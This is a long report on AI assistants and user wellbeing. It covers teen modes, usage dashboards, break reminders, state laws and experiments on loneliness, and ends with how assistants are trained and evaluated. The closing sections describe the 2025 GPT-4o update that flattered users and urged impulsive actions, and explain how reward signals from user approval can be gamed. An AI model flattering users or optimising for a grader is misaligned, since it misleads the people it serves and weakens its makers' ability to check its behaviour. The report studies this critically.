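A month later, OpenAI grouped its protections for minors under the name ChatGPT for Teens. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says users enter this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if the company's software estimates they are under 18. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025 as times when ChatGPT can't be used. That makes them a firmer limit than anything it offers adults.

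Two of the new tools respond to what a teenager is doing, regardless of how long they spend on it. During Study Hours, which the teenager or a parent sets, ChatGPT starts in a mode that asks guiding questions before giving answers. A "responsible homework reminder" appears when a teenager seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment, and points them to the same mode. Unlike a phone's timer, an assistant processes the request itself, so it can roughly distinguish "explain this proof" from "write my essay".

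It can also guess wrong, and teenagers can look for ways around it. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky ask how easily a teenager can bypass the homework reminder in the same chat, switch to another mode or log out. They add that the study tools sometimes leave young people to choose between getting an answer and learning step by step. A tired 14-year-old with an essay due in the morning has the same problem as Ben at minute 30, because the finished essay is available now and the benefit of learning comes later.

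### Claude's dashboard

Anthropic launched a dashboard called Reflect on July 9, 2026. It opens with a short summary of what the user has been doing with Claude over the past month, or up to a year. It then shows the user's most active day, peak hour and number of conversations, a chart of daily activity, and a breakdown of topics by percentage.

The dashboard also includes questions for users. The example in Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) is about what they want to keep doing themselves, even if Claude would be quicker. Neither a timer nor Google's "Why am I here?" covers which abilities people want to keep. Someone who lets Claude write every difficult email may spend very little time on it and still lose a skill they value. Users can discuss the question with Claude, so they can start another conversation with it to think about using it less.

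Claude's break reminders and quiet hours are optional, and Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* states that "Neither is a hard lock". The reminder appears after a user has spent a chosen amount of time with Claude in a day. Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard* lists settings of 15, 30 and 45 minutes, as well as every few hours. Users can then stop, snooze the reminder or dismiss it. If they open Claude during quiet hours, they see a message that they set this time aside, and they can choose "Continue".

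At launch, users could choose these settings only in a browser or the desktop app, although the settings then applied on their phones too. Someone who used Claude only on a phone might never have come across them.

The dashboard works only if the user has turned on Claude's memory, which draws on past chats. With memory on, the dashboard is available by default, though Claude doesn't generate a report until the user opens the page. Anthropic's *See your monthly recap* explains that the only way to remove the dashboard is to turn memory off. The link to memory is probably more of a nuisance for people who keep memory off for privacy, because they can't see the dashboard, though they can still set breaks and quiet hours.

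At launch, the report left out incognito chats, conversations connected to health apps, and work in Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and longer office tasks. If a programmer spent nine hours a day in Claude Code and ten minutes asking Claude about recipes, the report would have covered only the recipe chats.

Anthropic also never shows counts or percentages for sensitive or distressing topics, and never opens the summary with those topics. This is considerate, especially if someone else can see the screen. But a person who spends most of every evening talking to Claude about being lonely won't learn from the dashboard what share of their use that is. They may see details of support services, which could be more useful than a percentage.

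### Has the promised view of time spent arrived?

In July, Anthropic promised that Claude's Reflect dashboard would "soon" show total time spent. Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude* confirmed that this feature was missing at launch. It apparently still hadn't arrived by the end of November. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list no such addition up to November 6. Jalloh (2026), in *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced*, reports that Reflect left its test phase on November 24, and mentions topics and times of day but no total. Neither source is conclusive, because the release notes still omitted the November 24 change a day later and Jalloh's description is brief.

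The break reminder already has to count daily time across the user's devices, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the delay. Anthropic may be unsure what the total should include. Claude can work on a task for an hour while the user has lunch, and it isn't obvious whether that hour should count as time spent with Claude.

In the meantime, the dashboard counts conversations, which can be as misleading as counting minutes. Suppose Carla and Dev now spend their 90 minutes a day with Claude. Carla has one long conversation and Dev starts a new one on each of his thirty visits, so the dashboard shows 1 for her and 30 for him. If Carla is confiding in Claude about her marriage and Dev is looking up spellings, Dev has less reason to reconsider his use, even though his count is higher.

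### Does the dashboard promote Claude?

Some reporters noticed that a dashboard for thinking about one's use of Claude also encourages people to use it. The French technology site Begeek's *Reflect, le pari d'Anthropic pour faire de Claude un outil incontournable* (2026) called the dashboard practical on the surface but, underneath, a strategy to make Claude part of daily life. Engadget compared it to a cross between Apple's Screen Time and Spotify Wrapped, the yearly listening summary that Spotify users share with friends. When Engadget's reporter tried the dashboard, it suggested building a new "skill", a set of instructions that Claude can reuse.

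One part of the report assesses how well users delegate to Claude, describe what they want, judge the results and take responsibility for them. Each observation comes with a suggested next step, such as creating a skill or a project. A conversation started from one of these suggestions counts toward the user's plan limit like any other chat.

Anthropic presented Reflect as more than a way to cut down. It said users had asked how often to use AI, how to use it well and when to leave a task to a human, and advice on skills addresses the second question. A project that saves someone from explaining the same background every morning could reduce their time with Claude. But Apple's Screen Time doesn't suggest more things to do on an iPhone, and a company that sells subscriptions has an obvious interest in giving this kind of advice. Anthropic could test the effect by showing the dashboard to a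 random half of users, then asking both halves a few months later whether they use Claude as much as they want to. The critics are right if the people who saw it use Claude more and are no happier with how they use it.

Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* notes another peculiarity, that Claude helps users decide when not to use it. A fixed question written by the app's designers would avoid this, but it couldn't refer to anything the user had done.

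### Apple's announcement for Siri

Pritchard (2026) reported in June, in *Siri AI may actively encourage users to take a break from it*, that Apple's new Siri might suggest a break to someone who talks to it for too long. The report covered software Apple had announced, and it remains unconfirmed whether the version released to users in the fall included the feature.

Pritchard also asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and all three replied that they don't remind users to take breaks. ChatGPT had been showing break reminders for ten months by then. Its reply could still be accurate if the app shows the reminders and the model never suggests a break in conversation. Even so, a chatbot's answer is poor evidence of which protections its maker has built.

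### Companion chatbots and state law

Some companion chatbots, which are sold for relationships, had reminders before ChatGPT did. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in December 2024 that it would notify people after an hour-long session. It already displayed a notice in every chat that the character isn't a real person. In October 2025 it decided to end open-ended chats for under-18s. Until the ban took full effect that November, it limited them to two hours a day, which was unusually strict for a chatbot, and planned to lower the limit in steps. The company used the limit only to prepare teenagers for losing the feature.

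New York and California were among the first states to require reminders. New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025 and covers users of all ages. When an interaction begins, the company must tell the user that they aren't communicating with a human, but it doesn't have to give this opening notice more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the company must repeat the reminder at least every three hours. The law doesn't require the reminders to mention taking a break.

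California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours during a continuing interaction to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. For adults, the law requires only a notice that they are dealing with AI, and only if a reasonable person might otherwise think they were talking to a human.

Both laws could apply to a general-purpose assistant as well as to products sold as companions, depending on how the assistant behaves. California's definition covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over many interactions. New York's depends on features such as remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about emotions.

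California requires a break reminder only every three hours, so a 15-year-old who chats from 9 to 11:45 p.m. isn't entitled to one. Under Meta's agreement with the states, the same teenager would get a prompt on Instagram every 15 minutes, twelve times as often. Neither Carla's 90 minutes nor Dev's three-minute visits would trigger the California notice. The rule mainly reaches people in very long sessions, who may be most at risk, but it reaches them late in the evening.

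### Does it help to hear that a chatbot is an AI?

The legal notices combine a reminder to take a break with a reminder that the user is talking to an AI. The second is based on the assumption that people who remember this will be safer. That makes sense for young children and people who have been misled, but most users of a companion app already know that it is an AI.

The notice also doesn't address some of the beliefs that have caused alarm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who wrote to OpenAI's leaders in March 2025 because ChatGPT seemed to understand them as no person ever had and to be revealing mysteries of the universe. They knew it was an AI, which may be partly why it impressed them, so a message that ChatGPT isn't human doesn't contradict what they believed. OpenAI's rule for teenagers, that ChatGPT must not imply it has feelings or consciousness, comes closer to addressing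 such beliefs.

Labelling a reply as AI-written can change how people experience a conversation. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation and received a reply. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by humans, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Making a chatbot less satisfying may help someone who is neglecting friends for it, but someone with nobody else to talk to that night may just feel worse.

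In a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human could distress isolated people by emphasizing that their companion can never be fully part of their lives. They also argued that some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. They drew on related research and did not test the notices themselves. But lawmakers also had no trial showing that a notice every three hours protects anyone, and the interval has no more scientific basis than TikTok's 60 minutes.

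### How do the designs compare with those on phones?

| Feature | On by default? | What triggers it | Can the user carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminder | Yes | A long session, length unpublished | Yes |
| ChatGPT quiet hours for teenagers | No, a parent sets them | Time of day | Not in that account |
| Claude break reminder | No | Time in a day, chosen by the user | Yes |
| Claude quiet hours | No | Day and time, chosen by the user | Yes |
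| California's notice for minors | Yes | Three hours of continuing interaction | Yes |

Most of these features resemble those in earlier apps. ChatGPT's reminder is like YouTube's, except that it is on by default for adults too. Claude's controls are like those Instagram offered adults, and anyone can bypass them in a second. Neither assistant gives adults a limit that closes the app, like those in the Phone Dashboard trial, or even a short wait like Pause Point's. Claude has firm usage limits, but these are part of its payment plans, and Anthropic keeps them separate from the reminders.

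Claude's reminder improves on most break prompts in one respect, because it counts time over the whole day. Set to 30 minutes, it would appear at the end of Dev's tenth visit. ChatGPT's reminder depends on a long session, so he would probably never see it.

Assistants could move further from the phone model, because their conversations contain information about the user's purpose that a timer lacks. If Ben asks for help planning a trip at 11 p.m. and is still chatting about something else at 1 a.m., the assistant could mention that the plan is finished. The homework reminder is an early example of this approach. But it requires software to infer people's reasons from private conversations, and many adults would find a wrong guess about their motives more annoying than a reminder based on time.

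### What have the companies published?

OpenAI and Anthropic have released no figures on how often people see a break reminder, how many stop when they see one, or how they feel afterwards. Anthropic also hasn't published how many people have set a reminder or quiet hours. OpenAI does publish figures for other features. In the July post that announced more frequent reminders for teenagers, it reported that 18 million people a week use its interactive math and science lessons.

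Counting the people who leave after a reminder would exaggerate its effect. Suppose 20 of every 100 long sessions would have ended within five minutes anyway, and 23 end when the reminder appears. OpenAI could truthfully report that 23% of people stopped after seeing it, though it changed the outcome for only 3%. OpenAI could measure that difference by showing the reminder in a random half of long sessions. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, the test would need about 2,900 people in each half, which is feasible because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

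OpenAI promised to "measure and publish what we are learning" when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. It began with tests of how its models respond to teenagers on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. These tests matter more than break reminders, but they don't measure whether teenagers take breaks or parents use the controls.

Torney and Radesky approved of a separate version of ChatGPT for minors, but wanted to know how many parents and teenagers have linked their accounts, how well OpenAI detects teenagers who log out or lie about their age, how quickly safety alerts reach parents, and how often the system fails to send one. Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" after testing its 2025 parental controls, and Torney and Radesky warned that such controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. If parents link accounts on ChatGPT as rarely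 as they supervise teenagers on Instagram, its quiet hours are a firm limit for fewer than one teenager in 250.

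## What does using an AI assistant do to people's wellbeing?

Regular ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, according to an experiment from November 2026. Their mood didn't change significantly. Daily time spent with AI before the experiment didn't predict who benefited, but those who had been using ChatGPT the longest benefited most. In a much larger French trial, people who held a personal conversation with AI every day became lonelier, while several other trials found no effect on loneliness. If assistants make people lonelier mainly by replacing short conversations with other people, limits on long sessions will do little to reduce that loneliness.

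### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, copied the design of the Facebook deactivation experiments. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. They randomly assigned 306 of them to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on a phone, for messages sent during the break.

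About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. So the experiment mostly tested what happens when people lose help with things like shopping, recipes and work, rather than companionship.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. A drop of that size would take someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also had more frequent in-person contact (by 0.18 SD) and felt more socially supported (by 0.10 SD). In daily surveys they reported interacting with more people, and the gap between the groups widened as the break went on. They didn't spend significantly more time socializing on average, but that gap also grew from day to day.

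Working hours didn't change significantly, so people don't seem to have made time for the extra contact by working less. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* notes that the experiment didn't establish whether people got as much done in those hours, or whether the quality of their work was as good.

Neither mood nor broader psychological wellbeing changed significantly, but the experiment could have missed a small improvement. Two weeks after the break ended, mood was 0.08 SD better in the long-break group, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14 SD either way. That range includes the gains from leaving Facebook, which were 0.06 to 0.09 SD. A hedonist would therefore see little evidence of a benefit so far, but someone whose objective list includes friendship could count the extra contact as a gain in itself.

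### Minutes a day or length of use?

Zhao and colleagues checked whether people's earlier use predicted how much they gained from the break. The amount of time they said they spent with AI each day made almost no difference (0.002 SD), but people with older ChatGPT accounts had a larger drop in loneliness, by 0.11 SD. That figure appears to be for one standard deviation of account age. If so, users whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average became about 0.21 SD less lonely, while those whose accounts were one standard deviation newer hardly changed.

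Usage dashboards are based on the opposite assumption, that the people who spend the most time have the most reason to cut down. The researchers suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years. A new user might ask a colleague about a confusing tax form before trying ChatGPT. After two years, the same person may no longer think of asking the colleague, even if they still use ChatGPT for only 15 minutes a day.

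This is one of several possible explanations, because nobody randomly assigned people to open an account in 2023. Early users may have had different jobs or friends from those who joined later. The measure of daily time is also weak because people reported it themselves, and errors in their reports make a real relationship harder to find. The experiment also excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, so its results don't cover the lightest users.

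The contrast between length of use and daily time is also uncertain. Judging by the published p-values, each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.09 SD. The difference between them is 0.11 SD, with a margin of about 0.13, so it could be due to chance. The experiment gives some evidence that length of use matters and none that daily time does, but it can't show that length of use matters more.

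An earlier trial seems to point the other way. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) is the four-week study by MIT and OpenAI that led OpenAI's safety researchers to suggest a break reminder. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment significantly affected loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

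The researchers had not assigned anyone to use the chatbot more or less. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the questions they registered in advance were about voices and topics. Unhappy people may use chatbots more.

If so, the two studies are compatible. Suppose Ben is lonely after moving to a new city and talks to ChatGPT for two hours every evening. He would count as a heavy user with a bad outcome in the MIT trial. In the deactivation experiment, he might gain nothing from the break, because he still wouldn't know anybody in the city. The break reminder then wouldn't help him, even though the finding behind it would be true.

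### Did people ask each other instead?

AI could increase people's social contact by saving them time, some of which they would spend with friends. It could also reduce contact by replacing people they would otherwise have asked for help, which researchers call displacement. They would then also miss whatever else might have come up in the conversation. In the deactivation experiment, contact rose when people lost access to AI, which suggests that displacement outweighed any effect of time saved.

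This could happen without anyone looking for company from a chatbot. If Ana asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken, she gets a good answer in seconds. If she calls her father, she also hears about his knee, and he finds out that she is having people over. But calling him has drawbacks that asking ChatGPT doesn't, since he may be busy or may think she should know by now.

Zhao and colleagues looked for evidence of this in two ways. The first was a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They measured people's social lives one week into the break and their loneliness at the end. Extra time spent socializing accounted for a 0.025 SD drop in loneliness, about a quarter of the main effect, and greater satisfaction with social contact accounted for a 0.054 SD drop, about half. These estimates come from separate models and probably overlap,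 so they shouldn't be added together.

The study randomly assigned who took the long break, but not who saw more of their friends during it. Someone who made up with an old friend in the first week would socialize more and feel less lonely, whatever they did about ChatGPT. The estimate for time spent socializing is also very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost nothing (0.001 SD) to 0.057 SD. And neither measure covers whether people asked someone for help, which is the distinctive part of the theory.

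The written answers do address that. At the end of the break, the long-break group described how their social interactions had changed:

| What people wrote | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Little or no change | 42.3% |
| Social interactions improved | 41.5% |
| Social interactions got worse, or were mixed | 8.8% |
| Sought out more interaction | 18.8% |
| Had more free time or fewer distractions | 9.2% |
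| Felt more present or genuine in conversation | 8.5% |
| Turned to people for what they would have asked AI | 7.7% |

The last row directly supports the theory, but it represents only about one person in thirteen. To produce the whole average effect of 0.10 SD, each of them would have had to become 1.3 SD less lonely, which isn't plausible. More people may have asked a colleague something without thinking it worth writing down. But some of the benefit probably came from something else, such as spending less time looking at a screen. The researchers analyzed only the long-break group's answers, so they can't say how many people in the other group would have reported the same improvements.

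### How much weight can the experiment bear?

The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, of whom 1,250 qualified. People who would have wanted more than $40 a week were not eligible, and they may be the ones who would miss AI most. For example, someone who relies on it to write in a second language could find it harder to talk to people during a break.

The social outcomes are also self-reported, so expectations could have influenced them, as in the phone trials. Uneven dropout could also have biased the results. About 14% of the long-break group didn't complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, who stood to earn a bonus of $5.71 instead of $80. If the people who left the one-day group had busier social lives than those who stayed, the remaining members would look lonelier, and the break would seem to help more than it did. The researchers reweighted the data to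 allow for dropout and got similar estimates, so this bias is less likely but still possible. Nearly a fifth of those who finished the long break used AI at some point during it, which would make the break seem to help less, so a complete break might do somewhat more.

The effect is also small for an experiment of this size. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough participants to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than a single survey would have, but the result for loneliness (p = 0.028) isn't far from the usual cutoff of 0.05. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figure. OpenAI paid part of the participants' compensation through a research grant, but it had no role in the study, and the findings are not favorable to its product.

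The results from two weeks after the break are the hardest to interpret. Everyone could use AI again by then, but the long-break group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. This doesn't show that the benefit had grown, because only 442 people answered and the researchers compared the groups using a different method.

The long-break group also reported using AI less than the other group, by 0.43 SD. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, recorded use didn't differ significantly between the groups. The long-break group spent about 68 minutes less on ChatGPT over those two weeks than over the two weeks before the experiment, or about five minutes less a day.

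People may have gone back to ChatGPT for most things but kept up the contacts they had made, so their usage rose again while they stayed less lonely. That would fit the displacement theory well. Alternatively, people who had taken the long break may have described themselves as more changed than they were. If they overstated how much less they used AI, they may also have overstated how much less lonely they felt. The usage records are too few and too noisy to show which explanation is right, and they cover only ChatGPT, whereas the survey asked about AI use in general.

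### What happens when people talk to AI more?

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family, although they found the conversations pleasant.

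The two experiments changed AI use in opposite directions but reached matching conclusions about loneliness and contact. The French trial also found effects on mood, perhaps because it had about twenty times as many people. According to its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers planned for enough participants to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be very small.

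The French participants, though, were discussing personal matters with the chatbot. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that such conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, leaving people less inclined to go out. Being asked to dwell on one's problems every day might have that effect even without a chatbot. The researchers never saw the conversations, and the comparison group had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of daily dwelling on problems.

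Other trials did give the comparison group something to do. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian experiment with 296 new university students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

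In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. By the formula used earlier, a trial that small would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger, four times the effect in the deactivation experiment.

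Some research finds that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that people felt less lonely after using a companion app, about as much as after interacting with another person. The study measured how people felt around each conversation over a week. A chatbot could cheer someone up every evening and still leave them lonelier after a month if they stopped calling their friends. That risk is smaller for a person with no friends to call, which may be why a New York program that gave a chatbot to nearly 1,000 older adults reported a decline in loneliness.

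### Does the chatbot's manner matter?

Kirk's and Ibrahim's trials varied how a chatbot behaves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in measured amounts to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version about either personal matters or politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later.

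At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had talked to a warm version were sadder to part from it and more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependency. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

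The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Participants who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so Kirk and colleagues think the personal conversations were more a missed opportunity than a harm. This finding conflicts with the French result, but the British comparison is the weaker of the two because participants weren't randomly assigned to have one conversation or twenty.

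In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of flattery on 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Participants either had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them, or had no conversations with AI. People with the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), though they spent just as much time with others.

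The researchers think people came to judge their friends by a higher standard. People felt 0.56 points better understood by those around them than by the neutral chatbot, but the gap was only 0.13 points with the agreeable one. A chatbot that always takes your side is easier to talk to than a friend who says "I can see why she was annoyed", though the friend may be right. When another 500 people tried all three styles, 55% wanted to keep using the agreeable one.

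Repeated conversations seem to matter more than whether the chatbot has personal information about its user. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Repeated conversations changed how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it more than giving it personal information did. Kirk's trial likewise found no effect on emotional or social health from letting the model remember earlier chats.

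### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each trial compared AI with:

| Trial | Change in AI use | Compared with | Effect on social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | None for 14 days | None for one day | Less lonely, more contact |
| Fréget and colleagues | A personal conversation every day | Life as usual | Lonelier, less contact |
| UBC | Daily chat with a supportive chatbot | A daily journal entry | No difference in loneliness |
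| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Daily chat with a companion | Word games | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | A warm chatbot | A cold chatbot | No significant difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | An agreeable chatbot | A neutral chatbot | Less satisfying contact, same amount |
| MIT and OpenAI | Voice and type of conversation | Other voices and types | No significant difference |

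Only the studies in the first two rows compare more AI use with less and let people spend the freed time as they like. Both found an effect on loneliness and on time with other people. In most of the other comparisons, both groups lose about the same amount of time for human contact. People assigned to play word games for ten minutes can't spend that time talking to a friend, and people with a warm chatbot type for about as long as people with a cold one. If AI makes people lonely by replacing human contact, these comparisons would miss it.

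Observational studies that follow people over time fit this picture but can't test it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users about a year apart and linked chatbot companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 respondents answered the second survey. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, Folk and Dunn found that people who felt isolated were using chatbots more for company four months later, and that greater use predicted feeling more isolated later.

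### What could a time limit or a break prompt change?

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant five questions a day, spending two minutes on each. Without it, she would have taken three of them to her father, a neighbor or a colleague. Ben spends 90 minutes a night teaching himself to program with an assistant, and would otherwise have used a textbook.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the assistant | 10 minutes | 90 minutes |
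| Conversations with people replaced | 3 | 0 |
| Break prompt every 30 minutes of a session | Never appears | Appears at 30 and 60 minutes |
| Daily limit of 60 minutes | Never reached | Reached |
| Pause before each new chat | Five times | Once |

According to the displacement theory, Ana has more to gain than Ben from using AI less, but only Ben gets the prompt and hits the limit. Ranking people's harm by their minutes of use can therefore put them in the wrong order, which would help explain why daily time didn't predict who benefited from the break.

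Tightening the limit might not help Ana much. If she had only five minutes a day, she would probably keep asking the questions that are quickest to ask and most useful, and those may be the ones her father used to answer. A two-week ban, unlike a strict limit, removed the quick questions along with the long tasks.

The trials that changed people's attitudes to AI or to each other also used short conversations. Those in Kirk's trial lasted at most ten minutes, too short for even a 15-minute break reminder to appear. A reminder also wouldn't have made Ibrahim's chatbot less agreeable.

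Some existing tools come closer to the problem. A pause before each chat would at least reach Ana when she could call someone instead, but five pauses a day might only irritate her, and no one has tested whether they would lead to a call. Quiet hours could keep an assistant out of dinner, which the French participants ate alone more often, though Claude's quiet hours are easy to dismiss. Claude's dashboard includes a question about what Ana wants to keep doing herself. She could answer that she wants to keep asking her father about food, which she couldn't express through a setting in minutes.

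Long sessions may still be harmful. If Ben is still programming at 2 a.m., a prompt might get him to bed. Somebody who talks to a chatbot all evening instead of going out is losing human contact, and a timer would show the long session. The trials mostly studied ordinary adults, so a prompt may still be worth having for a few very heavy users even if it does nothing for Ana.

Not every replaced conversation is a loss. Ana's colleague may be relieved not to explain the expenses form for the fifth time, and a teenager may ask a chatbot something he would never have asked a person. The deactivation experiment measured only the people who gave up AI, not the fathers and colleagues they turned to, who may have enjoyed the calls or had less time for their own work.

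## How can an assistant be tested and trained for its users' wellbeing?

AI companies mostly test an assistant for its users' wellbeing by having another AI model grade its replies in difficult conversations. Grades have risen since 2025, and people in distress probably get better replies than they did then. But none of the tests described below compares the wellbeing of people using two versions of an assistant weeks later, which is how a company would find out whether a change had made users better off.

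### How an assistant differs from a feed

Unlike a feed, which selects posts that other people wrote, an assistant writes its own replies, and its maker trains it to write replies that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model responds to a prompt, the company rates the responses using several reward signals, and it then adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

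A good measure of wellbeing can therefore achieve more in an assistant than in a feed. Facebook could move a cruel comment down the page, but OpenAI can train ChatGPT not to write one. A bad measure can also do more damage. People took time to learn which posts earned points under Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, whereas training adjusts a model to its score directly. If a grader gives points for mentioning friends, the model will learn to mention friends, whether or not users then contact their friends.

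Minutes of use are an even weaker measure for assistants, because some of them work while the user is away. In September, OpenAI added a description of its always-on agents, called "dots", to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If Ben hands his email, bills and appointments to an agent, his time with it might fall from an hour a day to five minutes while he comes to rely on it far more. A dashboard would show that he had cut down. To measure his reliance, a company would have to count the decisions he hands over, or ask what he could still manage without the agent.

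### What does it mean when users come back?

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Judging an assistant by whether people did what they came for is better than counting minutes, because someone who fixes a spreadsheet in four minutes counts as a success. But OpenAI didn't explain how it knows what a person came for. Someone who wanted to be told they were right would also count as a success if the assistant told them so.

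A high return rate is harder to interpret. Suppose 100 people use ChatGPT on Monday and 70 come back on Tuesday. Some of the 70 have a new problem, and others are back because Monday's answer was wrong. A few open it out of habit, or ask it things they used to ask a colleague. The rate is 70% whatever their reasons. In the deactivation experiment, a break from AI reduced loneliness most among people with the oldest accounts, who count as the biggest successes under a retention measure.

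The time between visits also matters. Someone who returns every few months with a letter from the tax office is probably getting practical help, but someone who returns every night with the same worry may not be. OpenAI could learn more by reporting return rates separately for different kinds of use and by asking a sample of returning users whether their last problem stayed solved.

OpenAI argues that its interests match its users' because people who get real help will keep subscribing. Selling subscriptions does give a company less reason to increase usage time than selling ads does. But people also keep paying for products they feel they can't do without, so we can't use revenue to tell help from dependence either.

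### When users liked the wrong model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after finishing the release.

One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people can also prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, though it called this an early assessment.

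The checks before launch didn't stop the update. Automated tests looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of positive signals from users.

OpenAI had used approval both to help train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. The trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a model that had learned to please people would do well on the first two. A second measure is a useful check only if it has different weaknesses from the first.

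OpenAI promised to treat personality and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when trials with users look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests. By August it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness.

OpenAI was still under pressure to please users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Code Red Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* summarizes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives declared a "code orange" in October 2025. They reportedly said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time, OpenAI announced it would relax some restrictions and allow ChatGPT more "personality".

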